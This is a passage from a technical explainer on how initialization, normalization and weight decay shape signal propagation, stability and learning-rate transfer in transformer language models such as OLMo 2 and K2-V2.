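where $N$ is the number of layers. Suppose a 32-layer model has $\|v\| = 10$ and $\|v'\| = 20$. Then $\lambda = \ln(2)/32 \approx 0.022$, which is growth of 2.2% per layer. An exponent of 0.1 would mean 25-fold growth over the 32 layers, and −0.1 would leave 4% of the original length. The formula for gradients compares the same two layers in the same order, so a positive exponent there means that gradients shrink on their way back to the input.

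In a 32-layer OLMo 2 model, each layer adds two normalized vectors to the residual stream, one from attention and one from the MLP. If these vectors point in unrelated directions at initialization, their squared lengths add, so the stream's root mean square is about $\sqrt{2}$ after the first layer and $\sqrt{64} = 8$ after the last. The ratio is 5.7, which gives an exponent of roughly 0.054. The stream therefore grows slightly at initialization, but only as the square root of depth, so the exponent falls toward zero as the model gets deeper. At 64 layers, the depth of the largest OLMo 2 model, it is about 0.03.

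Walsh and colleagues found that the new initialization kept the exponents for both activations and gradients closer to zero than the old one did across the widths they tested. The widest of these models was as wide as the full 7-billion-parameter model.

This result is slightly odd, because the old rule looks more level on paper. It makes the mean square of layer $l$'s contribution proportional to $1/l$, so 32 layers together add only about 4 times as much as the first layer, compared with 32 times if all contributions are equal. Averaging the token vectors may explain part of the result. Two tokens with vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average is (3, 0), with length 3. For a large number of tokens whose vectors have a typical cosine similarity of $c$, the average has about $\sqrt{c}$ times the length of a single vector. If $c$ rises from 0.02 to 0.5 over 32 layers,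 the average becomes five times longer and $\lambda$ is 0.05, even though no token's vector has grown. The exponent therefore reflects both signal growth and tokens becoming more alike, which is a separate problem.

The second argument for the new initialization concerns width. Developers like to tune settings such as the learning rate on small models and reuse them on large ones. In theory, this works if the size of each activation, and of each update to it, stays fixed as the width $d$ grows, so the lengths of the activation and update vectors should rise with $\sqrt{d}$. The gradient norms correlated positively with $\sqrt{d}$ under the new initialization but not under the old one.

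This is weaker evidence than the growth exponents because it uses gradients as a stand-in for updates, and AdamW divides out most of a gradient's overall size. The released models do not test the prediction either, since their peak learning rates were 0.0003 for the 7-billion-parameter version, 0.0009 for the 13-billion and 0.0006 for the 32-billion.

### What the stability tests isolated

Walsh and colleagues tested the new initialization directly by shortening the warm-up until the old one quickly produced spikes, then switching to the new one. They measured the result with a spike score, the percentage of values in a series that lie at least seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 values. The gradient norm's score fell from 0.40% to 0.03%, or from about one step in 250 to one in 3,300. The loss did not spike at all with the new initialization. The difference held at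 other model sizes and training lengths, though models with the new initialization learned slightly more slowly.

The size of each update relative to the weight may explain both effects. An AdamW step changes each weight by up to roughly the learning rate, regardless of the weight's size. At OLMo 2 7B's peak learning rate of 0.0003, one step can change a typical weight in the last layer's output matrix by 15% under the old rule and by 1.5% under the new one. Large relative changes early in training would make a run faster and more fragile, especially with a short warm-up. If this is right, the new initialization helped as much by slowing the late layers as by leveling the signal, and the growth exponent does not measure the slowing. Walsh and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate the two, such as keeping the old initialization and lowering the learning rate of the late output matrices.

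The other changes went through tests of varying quality:

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Removing documents with long repeated sequences | Fewer gradient spikes, but the slow rise of the gradient norm continued |
| Normalizing block outputs, plus QK-norm | Poor results separately; together, spike score down from 0.108 to 0.069 and slower growth of the gradient norm |
| No weight decay on embeddings | Spike score down from 0.16 to 0.092 |
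| Lowering AdamW's $\epsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ | Gradient norm settled sooner and lower, and the loss improved faster |
| RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm without learned gains | No difference |
| Z-loss | No comparison with and without it |

QK-norm normalizes queries and keys before the model compares them. Z-loss is a small penalty that keeps the output logits from growing, and Walsh and colleagues adopted it because it had helped other teams. The data filter removes documents in which a sequence of up to 13 tokens repeats 32 times or more.

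The spike scores in the table cannot be ranked or added up, because each comparison started from a different baseline. The report's figure comparing a jagged OLMo-0424 run with a smooth OLMo 2 run shows the effect of all the changes at once, along with new training data, so it supports the recipe as a whole but provides little evidence about the initialization.

*SIGMA* (2025), which describes a system for training large models on new, unreliable hardware, provides some independent support for the initialization itself. It compares a single standard deviation with the default of the Megatron training library, which divides the standard deviation of every output matrix by $\sqrt{2L}$ in an $L$-layer model. In test models with 17 billion parameters, of which 2 billion were active for any one token, the single standard deviation again gave a smoother loss and fewer gradient spikes. According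 to *SIGMA*, DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 were also initialized with a single standard deviation.

The SIGMA team also found that the average norm of the MLP weights generally rises with depth in the successful open models they examined. In one of their own runs, which collapsed after 30,000 steps, the middle layers already had much smaller norms than the rest after 6,000 steps. In the comparison of initializations, the model with a single standard deviation developed this rise with depth within 5,000 steps, while the other did not. The starting scale can therefore affect weight norms for thousands of steps, although the evidence is one pair of runs.

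### Two ways for attention to fail at the start

The recursions for plain networks track one input at a time, but attention mixes many tokens. Attention can fail at initialization in two ways. In rank collapse, the vectors of all tokens in a text become nearly identical. In entropy collapse, each token attends to only a handful of others, determined by the random weights. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) derives both failures from one theory.

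The boundary between them depends on the spread of the attention logits. At initialization, the logits of one query are roughly Gaussian with some standard deviation $s$. The softmax divides by the sum of $e^a$ over all $T$ logits $a$, and on average most of this sum comes from logits near $s^2$. The largest of $T$ Gaussian logits is about $s\sqrt{2\ln T}$. If $s^2$ lies below this maximum, many logits contribute and attention spreads over much of the text. If $s^2$ lies above it, the sample contains no such logits, and the few largest take nearly all the attention. The two regimes meet at

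$$s = \sqrt{2\ln T},$$

which is about 4.1 for a text of 4,096 tokens.

Giorlandino and Goldt obtained this threshold from a statistical physics model with the same mathematical form. They write $s = \beta\sqrt{\ln T}$, so the critical $\beta$ is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for normalized, unrelated token vectors. Above this value, the sum of the squared attention weights tends to $1 - \sqrt{2}/\beta$. At $\beta = 1.8$ the sum is 0.21, as if each token attended to about five others, regardless of the text's length.

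Below the threshold, every position receives almost the same average of the values, which makes the tokens more similar. Only the skip connection preserves their differences. If the skip connection multiplies the stream by $\alpha$ and a value matrix multiplies the mean square by $\sigma_v^2$, then one attention layer multiplies a small cosine similarity between tokens by about $1 + \sigma_v^2/\alpha^2$. With $\sigma_v^2 = 0.2$, this factor is 1.2 for an ordinary skip connection and 1.05 for one twice as strong. Over 60 layers, 1.2 compounds to 56,000 and 1.05 to 19. The similarity cannot exceed one, so the tokens in the network with ordinary skip connections become identical long before the last layer. The MLPs also make the tokens more similar.

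Repeating this calculation for many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives a trainability diagram. Giorlandino and Goldt drew one for a 60-layer BERT-style model, a post-norm transformer that fills in masked words and lets every token attend to all the others. Rank collapse occurs in one region and entropy collapse in another. The trainable region has small query and key weights and strong skip connections. The limit on $\beta$ is the same at any depth, but deeper models need stronger skip connections.

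They checked the diagram by training models on simple children's stories. With the usual small query and key weights ($\beta \approx 0.02$), 60-layer models trained at $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 2$ but failed at $\alpha = 1$, the ordinary skip connection. With $\beta = 1.8$, models failed at all three values of $\alpha$, even though they had only 12 layers to rule out rank collapse as the cause.

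The theory predicts that, in the regime where models train, the gradients for the query and key matrices vanish at initialization as texts get longer, because nearly uniform attention hardly responds to small changes in the logits. Models still learn because the embeddings receive gradients through the skip connections from the first backward pass, and their updates break the symmetry that made the other gradients vanish. The right initialization can therefore be one where the query and key gradients vanish.

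Neither OLMo initialization comes close to entropy collapse. For normalized inputs and a width of 4,096, the attention logits start with a standard deviation of 1 under the old rule and 1.64 under the new one, and QK-norm would set it to about 1 under either. These values are well below the collapse threshold of 4.1, and also below half of it, where Giorlandino and Goldt expect real texts to start deviating from the theory. The logits can still become dangerously large later, once training has enlarged the queries and keys.

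Rank collapse is harder to judge because OLMo is a decoder, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. The theory covers this case only approximately, and only for tokens late in the text, but it predicts that collapse happens much later with pre-norm than with post-norm.

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, studied a related collapse in networks built only from MLP blocks. He measured the effective rank of the whole network's Jacobian, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which gradients can pass from output to input. Each block removes some directions, but the skip connection lets the gradient bypass the block. Post-norm keeps each block's share of the signal constant, so the rank keeps falling until few directions remain. When a model normalizes only the inputs or the outputs of its blocks, the residual stream grows, each block's share falls with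 depth, and the rank levels off.

Everett trained such networks on CIFAR-10 over a grid of depths and initial weight scales. Pre-norm networks trained at every setting, while post-norm networks fell to chance accuracy when they were deep and started with large weights. Networks with normalized block outputs, as in OLMo 2, behaved much like pre-norm networks. For pre-norm networks and those with normalized outputs, the initial scale has little influence on whether a network trains at all. This fits the OLMo comparison, in which the old initialization produced a working 7-billion-parameter model and the new one made training smoother.

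### Transformers without normalization

If normalization makes a model less sensitive to its starting weights, removing it should make those weights matter more. Some recent transformers replace each normalization layer with an S-shaped function applied to every entry separately. Dynamic Tanh uses $\tanh(\alpha h)$, and its variant Derf uses the similar error function. Here $\alpha$ is a learned number that sets the steepness and is unrelated to the skip connection.

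In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) calculated how the mean squared gradient grows as it propagates back through both kinds of model. LayerNorm divides by the size of the stream, so a pre-norm MLP multiplies the mean squared gradient by $1 + c/q$, where $q$ is the mean square of the stream's entries and $c$ depends on the MLP's weights. Since $q$ grows in proportion to depth, the factor at block $b$ is about $1 + k/b$. The product of these factors over $B$ blocks grows like $B^k$, where $k$ is at most one, however large the initial weights are.

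An S-shaped function passes gradients only where it is steep, near zero. As the stream grows, its entries spread out in proportion to $\sqrt{q}$, so the share of entries in the steep part falls only as $1/\sqrt{q}$. The factor at block $b$ becomes about $1 + k'/\sqrt{b}$, and the product over $B$ blocks grows like $e^{2k'\sqrt{B}}$. Larger starting weights can make $k'$ arbitrarily large.

For the default weights of a standard vision transformer, $k$ is about 0.66, so making the pre-norm model four times deeper multiplies the growth of the mean squared gradient by 2.5. Without normalization, the same change roughly squares the growth, because $\sqrt{4B} = 2\sqrt{B}$. A small $\alpha$ reduces the growth, but a deeper model needs an even smaller $\alpha$.

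Alekseev tested this by training vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Pre-norm models learned at about the same speed at every depth. Derf models learned more slowly as they got deeper and eventually failed, though models with smaller starting values of $\alpha$ could be deeper before failing. In 12-block models, Alekseev multiplied the initial MLP and attention weights by up to four, except those for queries and keys, to avoid entropy collapse. The pre-norm models stayed stable over the whole range, but the Derf models with larger $\alpha$ did not. A lower learning rate or a longer warm-up helped them. Starting with $\alpha = 0.1$ avoided the instability but made learning much slower.

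Most of these runs lasted only 10 to 20 passes over the data, with one run per setting, so they show where large instabilities occur but not which design ends up better. A developer who removes normalization has to choose the weight scale, $\alpha$, depth and learning rate together, much as developers of plain networks did in 2015.

### What remains after trillions of tokens

OLMo 2 7B's main training stage took about 930,000 steps and covered 3.9 trillion tokens. By the end, weight decay alone would have reduced the original random values to about a hundred-millionth of their size, so the initialization can matter later only through its effect on earlier training. Its clearest benefit came early, when the weights were still near their starting values, the learning rate was rising, and divergence would have ended the run.

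Initialization alone could not keep the embeddings at a stable scale. With weight decay, they shrank steadily during training. This made the residual stream smaller in the early layers, which enlarges the gradients that pass back through a normalization layer. Turning off weight decay for the embeddings prevented the shrinkage, and their norms settled.

Keeping activations and gradients level at initialization also does not necessarily give the lowest loss. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a smaller initialization scale than usual lowers the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. The paper attributes the shrinking benefit to two side effects: activations become too small relative to the constant that normalization layers add to avoid dividing by zero, and attention concentrates more on the first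 token. Removing both side effects restored the gain.

The standard deviation of 0.02 is still the default in the institute's training code, according to *DepthBench* (2026). The 7-billion-parameter version of the institute's next model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares it with a hybrid model that replaces three out of every four attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The hybrid learned more from the same amount of data, and the paper suggests greater training stability as one possible reason. If that is right, and if Olmo 3 kept the default initialization, then Olmo 3 started with level activations and gradients, and a change in architecture could still make training more stable.

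## How weight decay replaces the initial weight norms in Llama-style training

During OLMo 2's main training stage, weight decay shrank the initial random values to almost nothing, and AdamW's updates kept the matrices from vanishing. At each step, decay removes a fixed fraction of a matrix, so it removes more when the norm is larger, while AdamW adds about the same amount whatever the norm. The norm settles where the two cancel. This equilibrium norm depends on the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, not on the initialization.

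### The equilibrium and its time scale

An AdamW step multiplies a matrix by $1-\eta\lambda$ and then adds an update. Assume that the update has a root mean square of one before the learning rate scales it, and that it is perpendicular to the current weights. Gradients of scale-invariant weights are always perpendicular to them, and a random direction among millions of dimensions nearly is. The squared lengths then add, by Pythagoras. Write $\rho_t$ for the root mean square of the matrix's entries at step $t$, which is its norm divided by the square root of the number of entries:

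$$\rho_{t+1}^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\rho_t^2 + \eta^2.$$

At equilibrium $\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t$. Dropping the tiny term in $\eta^2\lambda^2$ leaves $2\eta\lambda\,\rho^2 = \eta^2$, so

$$\rho_\infty = \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \rho_t^2 \approx \rho_\infty^2 + (\rho_0^2 - \rho_\infty^2)\,e^{-2\eta\lambda t}.$$

The gap in the squared size shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps.

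With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.0003$ and weight decay of $\lambda = 0.1$, the equilibrium entry size is $\sqrt{0.0015} \approx 0.039$, and the time scale is about 17,000 steps. Entries that start at 0.02, about half the equilibrium size, reach 0.033 after one time scale and 0.038 after three. Entries that start at 0.002, like those in the late output matrices of OLMo-0424, reach 0.031 after one time scale, so the tenfold difference at the start has shrunk to 7%.

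The relative update begins at $0.0003/0.02 = 1.5\%$ and falls to

$$\frac{\eta}{\rho_\infty} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda} \approx 0.77\%.$$

In equilibrium, the relative update depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and the weight decay $\lambda$ only through their product, so weight decay acts as a second learning rate. Doubling $\eta$ and halving $\lambda$ doubles the equilibrium norm but leaves the relative update unchanged.

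AdamW's momentum averages recent gradients. If these are unrelated to each other, a single step has a root mean square of only about $0.23\eta$. But successive steps average many of the same gradients, so the total movement over many steps is the same as without averaging, and the equilibrium norm doesn't change. If successive gradients agree, the weights grow faster than the recursion predicts. Kosson and colleagues list this among the reasons why the recursion is only a guide. Norms in real training often settle near the predicted value, but sooner than the formula predicts.

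Han (2025), in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks and Large Language Models*, tracked a small 12-layer GPT-2-style model whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard deviations of its query, key and value weights grew and then settled into narrow bands, as the recursion suggests. But they grew much faster in the layers nearest the input than in later ones. The recursion gives every matrix with the same $\eta$ and $\lambda$ the same time scale, so it leaves out something that varies with depth. Han guesses that gradients near the input are less noisy.

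### When the learning rate falls

Most developers lower the learning rate over a run. The equilibrium falls with the square root of the learning rate, and the time scale grows in inverse proportion to it. In the example above, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak reduces the equilibrium to 0.012 and lengthens the time scale to 167,000 steps. The norm therefore shrinks late in training but lags increasingly behind the equilibrium, and it hardly changes once the learning rate is close to zero.

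Wen and colleagues recorded this pattern while training a 1.2-billion-parameter model with AdamW. The norms of the query, key and value matrices rose quickly during warm-up in all 32 layers, then declined with the learning rate.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) found the same decline in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, when they were trained with Muon. In the largest model, with 932 million parameters, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak and the average weight size fell by about 60%. The square-root rule predicts a 68% drop.

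Apte also measured the angle between Muon's updates and the weights. The updates pointed slightly outward throughout training, and at low learning rates the fitted cosine between the update and the outward direction was about 0.007. Even this small outward component doubles the equilibrium norm at the final learning rate, because the outward parts of thousands of updates add up directly, while the perpendicular parts add only their squared lengths to the squared norm.

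### Without weight decay

Setting $\lambda = 0$ in the recursion gives

$$\rho_t^2 = \rho_0^2 + \eta^2 t,$$

so the norm grows forever, eventually as the square root of time, and the relative update falls toward $1/\sqrt{t}$. After a million steps at a constant rate of 0.0003, the entries would have grown from 0.02 to 0.30, and one step would change them by 0.1%. Doubling the learning rate would not help, because the weights would be twice as large too.

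Researchers saw both effects well before they had this formula for AdamW. Van Laarhoven worked out the balance for plain gradient descent, whose steps also shrink as the weights grow, and found an equilibrium norm proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) then found that in an image classifier with batch normalization but no weight decay, the growing norm cut the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) examined 104 checkpoints of Google's T5-base, a transformer with 220 million parameters. The norm of its weights grew as the square root of the number of steps, faster in the later layers than in the earlier ones, and the direction of its weight vector changed less and less between checkpoints.

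Weight norms that only grow also retain the effects of earlier training. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) describes runs that applied decay early and then switched it off. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the weight norms were 12–16% of those in a run without decay when decay was switched off, and still only 60–66% at the end of training. Smaller weights make relative updates larger, and in a 162-million-parameter model the relative updates stayed larger than in the no-decay run until the end of training. However, the increase was smaller than the norms alone would predict. At one checkpoint, it was 7% instead of the predicted 17%.

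Wen and colleagues compared runs with and without weight decay under the same learning rate schedule. The run with decay had higher loss at first but lower loss at the end, which fits the idea that decay keeps the relative update from shrinking too early. This shrinking could also leave a model less able to learn from later fine-tuning.

### Which norms still matter

In a pre-norm block, the learned gains before attention and the MLP can cancel some but not all changes in the weight norms. In Llama-style models, the MLP passes one of two intermediate vectors through SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and then multiplies the two vectors entry by entry.

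| Matrix | What a larger norm changes | What can cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Attention logits | The gains in front, or QK-norm |
| Value and attention output | Attention's addition to the stream | Normalization of the block's output |
| MLP gate | Input to SiLU | The gains in front |
| Second MLP input matrix | Size of the MLP's hidden values | The gains in front, or normalization of the block's output |
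| MLP output | The MLP's addition to the stream | Normalization of the block's output |

Suppose weight decay halves every matrix in a block and the normalization gains double. The attention logits don't change, because they include the query and key matrices once each and the gains twice. Attention's addition to the residual stream halves, because it includes the value and output matrices once each but the gains only once. The MLP's addition also halves. OLMo 2 normalizes both additions, which removes this effect.

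Kosson and colleagues observed this compensation in a Llama-style model 2,048 units wide by varying $\eta$ and $\lambda$ with their product fixed. In the block they examined, the gains almost perfectly offset the change in the query matrix's norm, so the queries stayed the same size. The gains also kept the input to SiLU roughly constant, but the sizes of both additions to the residual stream varied strongly with the weight decay. Later normalization layers would cancel a change that scaled every addition and the embeddings equally, but an uneven change alters how much each block contributes relative to the others.

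### What μP assumes

μP, the Maximal Update Parameterization, is the best-known method for carrying a learning rate over from a small model to a large one. Yang and Hu introduced it in 2021, and Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A are among the models trained with variants of it. μP is designed so that a training step changes each layer's output by a similar amount at any width.

Kosson and colleagues restate this aim in terms of relative updates. For a layer $Y = WX$, where $X$ holds the inputs of a whole batch,

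$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = \frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}, \qquad \alpha_W = \frac{\|WX\|}{\|W\|\,\|X\|}, \qquad \alpha_{\Delta W} = \frac{\|\Delta W X\|}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|X\|}.$$

Each $\alpha$ measures how well a matrix lines up with the inputs, and $\alpha_{\Delta W}/\alpha_W$ is the alignment ratio.

Random starting weights have no relation to their inputs, so $\alpha_W$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a layer with $n$ inputs. An update based on a single example lines up with that example's input, so $\alpha_{\Delta W}$ equals one at any width. μP therefore assumes that the alignment ratio, $\alpha_{\Delta W}/\alpha_W$, grows as $\sqrt{n}$. With perfectly aligned updates, this ratio is about 11 at a width of 128 and 45 at a width of 2,048, so changing the weights by 1% would change the output by about 11% in the narrow model and 45% in the wide one.

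To even this out, μP shrinks the relative update by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ when the width grows by a factor of $m$. The initial weights are already smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, so with Adam-type optimizers the learning rate must be divided by $m$.

The developer must then choose how to scale the weight decay $\lambda$. Standard scaling leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, so the product $\eta\lambda$ falls by a factor of $m$ and the equilibrium relative update falls by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, as μP prescribes. Independent scaling multiplies $\lambda$ by $m$, which keeps the product fixed. Once the norms reach equilibrium, the relative update is then the same at every width, and μP's correction disappears. Several groups found that independent scaling transfers learning rates better, although standard scaling should do so if μP's assumptions held throughout training. Kosson and colleagues later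 investigated the reason.

### The Llama runs

The experiments used Llama-style models with 20 blocks and widths from 128 to 2,048, the largest with about a billion parameters. Each run had 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each. The learning rate rose for the first 10% of the steps and then fell linearly to zero. The table gives the lowest validation loss for each width, with the base learning rate that produced it in parentheses. The base rate is the value before μP divides it by the width factor, so good transfer means the best base rate stays the same down a column.

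| Width | Independent scaling | Standard scaling | No weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.030 (0.008) | 4.032 (0.008) | 4.037 (0.016) |
| 256 | 3.607 (0.008) | 3.597 (0.016) | 3.634 (0.032) |
| 512 | 3.263 (0.016) | 3.258 (0.032) | 3.283 (0.064) |
| 1,024 | 2.991 (0.008) | 2.989 (0.032) | 3.012 (0.064) |
| 2,048 | 2.801 (0.008) | 2.798 (0.064) | 2.815 (0.064) |

The best base learning rate is the same at widths 128 and 2,048 with independent scaling, but eight times higher at 2,048 with standard scaling. The losses in the two columns hardly differ, so standard scaling produces about as good a model if the developer tunes the large model directly. But μP is meant to let developers tune only the small model, and with standard scaling the rate they find there is too low for the large one.

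At width 2,048, the best settings are an actual learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay of 1.6 under independent scaling, and 0.004 and 0.1 under standard scaling. At the peak learning rate, the equilibrium sizes of the entries are 0.0125 and 0.14, more than a factor of ten apart. The products $\eta\lambda$ are 0.0008 and 0.0004, only a factor of two apart, and the losses differ by 0.003. The relative update evidently matters far more in these runs than the norm.

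Kosson and colleagues then measured the alignment ratio during training. It started high and dependent on width, as μP assumes, but soon fell to about one at both widths they compared. Halfway through training it was near one in all layers, whereas under μP's assumption it would be about 45 in most layers of the wide model. If the ratio is one at every width, the relative update should also be the same at every width, and independent scaling achieves this. The ratio fell in the same way without weight decay, so weight decay does not cause the fall.

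### Why the alignment disappears

μP's theory takes the width to infinity while the batch stays finite. In these runs the batch contained about a million tokens and the layers had at most 6,144 inputs.

An update combines the gradients of all the tokens in a batch. A token's own gradient lines up perfectly with that token's input. Every other token's gradient lines up by chance, to a degree of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, but there are $B-1$ of them, and their random effects together grow as $\sqrt{B}$. At a width of 2,048 and a batch of a million tokens, the combined interference is about $\sqrt{B/n} \approx 23$ times as large as the token's own effect. Kosson and colleagues approximate the result as

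$$\alpha_{\Delta W} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{B} + \frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the squared size of the average gradient divided by that of the noise around it.

Early in training, different tokens produce largely similar weight changes, so $\varphi$ is large and the width hardly affects the update alignment. At $\varphi = 0.1$, the alignment is about 0.3 at both 128 and 2,048 inputs. Once the easy improvements are gone, $\varphi$ falls toward zero and $1/n$ dominates. The alignment at 2,048 inputs is then about 0.02, the same as for random weights.

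The weights also change. Once decay has removed the initial values, a matrix is a weighted sum of past updates, with recent ones counting most. If those updates line up with the inputs about as well as the current update does, the ratio is close to one. Kosson and colleagues present this part of the explanation as more of an intuition than a derivation.

### The case for μP

μP is right about the start of training, when large changes do the most damage. Combined with independent scaling, it makes the first relative update $m$ times smaller than it would be without μP at the same $\eta\lambda$. This factor fades as the norms approach equilibrium. μP thus acts as an extra learning rate warm-up whose strength adjusts itself to the width.

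Ordinary warm-up does not fully replace μP's scaling. Kosson and colleagues trained the same models without it, using linear warm-ups over 10% or 50% of the run, and the learning rate transferred less well across widths. Adding an exponential warm-up that started at $1/m$ of the normal rate gave good transfer, though it needed tuning and was slightly less stable at high learning rates. At width 2,048, the 10% linear warm-up without μP reached the lowest training loss, 2.785 compared with 2.792 with μP. But its best learning rate at that width was half its best at width 128, while μP's best rate was the same at all three widths tested. In image classifiers, the extra warm-up made no difference to transfer or stability.

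Another of their experiments held each matrix at its starting norm, as the Hyperball optimizer also does. In 100-step runs, the best relative learning rate fell as width increased, much as μP predicts, but in runs of 1,000 or 20,000 steps it barely changed with width.

These experiments tested μP's learning rate rule without its special treatment of the output layer, and only for changes in width. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) tested models that grow deeper as well as wider, using a version of Muon as the optimizer. The best learning rate did not transfer under the standard parameterization. It transferred approximately under a μP-style alternative, which also generally reached a lower loss, but a different μP-style rule for depth failed. For AdamW, *GQA-μP* (2026) requires the decay and the gradient update to stay in proportion as the model widens. It concludes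 that $\lambda$ should grow with width, which is independent scaling derived from within the μP approach.

Independent scaling may also need adjusting, because Kosson and colleagues used the same number of steps at every width, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter. With $\eta\lambda$ held constant, the best learning rate drifted downward as width increased. Reducing the weight decay to keep the total shrinkage over a run the same at every width made the drift visibly smaller. This suggests that the equilibrium's time scale should be a fixed fraction of the run across model sizes.

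### Gradients that rise late in training

As the learning rate falls, the norm of scale-invariant weights shrinks toward a lower equilibrium, which makes their gradient grow. This growth can look alarming in the training logs, and Wen and colleagues saw it in their 1.2-billion-parameter run.

Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, worked out the relation for plain gradient descent. Replacing $\eta^2$ in the recursion with the squared length of an actual gradient step gives

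$$2\eta\lambda\,\|W\|^2 = \eta^2\|g\|^2, \qquad \frac{\|g\|}{\|W\|} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}.$$

Every normalized layer should converge to the same ratio. In an image classifier with a constant learning rate, the layers began with different ratios and soon converged to the predicted one. When the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value, the predicted ratio triples. For AdamW, Defazio derived the same formula with norms that weight each entry by its typical gradient size.

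Defazio then trained a 120-million-parameter Llama-style model on 200 billion tokens, and its gradient norm more than doubled toward the end. Runs of 10 billion tokens, a common length for testing optimizers, were too short to show the effect. Defazio proposes multiplying the weight decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak. The predicted ratio is then $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta_{\max}}$, which does not change with the schedule. In the language model, this correction removed most of the late rise in gradient norm, kept the weight norms much steadier and lowered the loss, even though Defazio had tuned the learning rate separately for each version.

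Apte tested the same correction with Muon on models of up to 932 million parameters. The weight norms stayed nearly constant after warm-up, and the largest model needed about 30% fewer steps to match the best loss of ordinary Muon. Muon's update size does not depend on the gradient's size, so steadier gradients cannot explain this improvement. According to Apte, Thinking Machines Lab used a similar rule for its large model Inkling and reported stable weight norms.

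Part of the gain may come from the relative update falling more steeply as the learning rate drops. At equilibrium under ordinary decay, a tenfold drop in the learning rate lowers the relative update only to 32% of its previous value, because the weights shrink too, whereas under the corrected rule the weights keep their size and the relative update drops to 10%. Apte gave both versions the same learning rate schedule and $\lambda$, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit a developer could get by lowering the learning rate further under ordinary decay.

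### Loss spikes from small norms

Weight decay can also make a norm too small. For scale-invariant weights, halving the norm doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Gradient descent along a direction with curvature $h$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$ at each step, so if $\eta h$ exceeds 2, it overshoots the minimum by more each time. Training is stable at $\eta h = 0.8$, but halving the norm raises $\eta h$ to 3.2, and the loss increases rapidly.

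Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, turned this into a lower limit on the norm. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature with respect to the scale-invariant weights $u$, training becomes unstable when their norm falls below

$$c^* = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\,\|u\|^2\lambda_{\max}}{2}}.$$

Shrinking the weights alone does not change the product $\|u\|^2\lambda_{\max}$, so the limit stays fixed while the norm approaches it. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, stronger weight decay caused loss spikes only when the network had batch or layer normalization. The spikes coincided with periods when a layer's norm stayed below a closely related limit based on the curvature along the gradient.

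They also trained a Llama-style model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5 or 1. The loss spiked more often as the decay increased. Exempting the MLP matrices from decay reduced the spikes and lowered the loss. They chose these matrices because, in a toy transformer, the direction of greatest curvature lay mostly in the MLPs.

The theory applies less directly to language models than to the digit classifiers. The limit applies to plain gradient descent. AdamW divides each step by the typical gradient size, which grows as the norm shrinks, so under AdamW the risk should rise in proportion to $1/\|u\|$ instead of $1/\|u\|^2$. The decay in these runs was also five to ten times the common value of 0.1. Strong decay does not necessarily ruin a run, though. The best width-2,048 model of Kosson and colleagues with independent scaling had $\lambda = 1.6$,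 with a learning rate half the peak used by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also set $\beta_2$ to 0.999, against 0.95 in the Llama runs, and they cite earlier work in which a lower $\beta_2$ reduced spikes.

### The K2-V2 logs

K2-V2 is a 70-billion-parameter model from LLM360, an open-source project of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. LLM360 published the model's training history, so the predictions above can be checked against a run hundreds of times larger than most of the experiments they are based on.

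*K2-V2* (2025) gives a peak learning rate of 0.00015, a weight decay of 0.05 and 1.25 million steps. The team chose the decay to set the ratio of the time scale to the length of the run. Both settings are half those of the worked example, so the equilibrium is again 0.039, but the time scale is four times longer, at about 67,000 steps. With a cosine schedule, starting entries of 0.02 and no warm-up, the recursion puts the peak of the weight norm at about step 215,000, without any fitted constants. This is close to the logged parameter norm, which peaked near step 200,000 and then drifted down.

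Near the end of the run, the loss and the parameter norm stopped moving once the learning rate dropped below 1% of its peak, which also fits the recursion. At 1% of the peak, the time scale is 6.7 million steps, five times the length of the run. The team then held the learning rate at 1% of the peak instead of letting it fall to zero, and reports that this prevented the stagnation.

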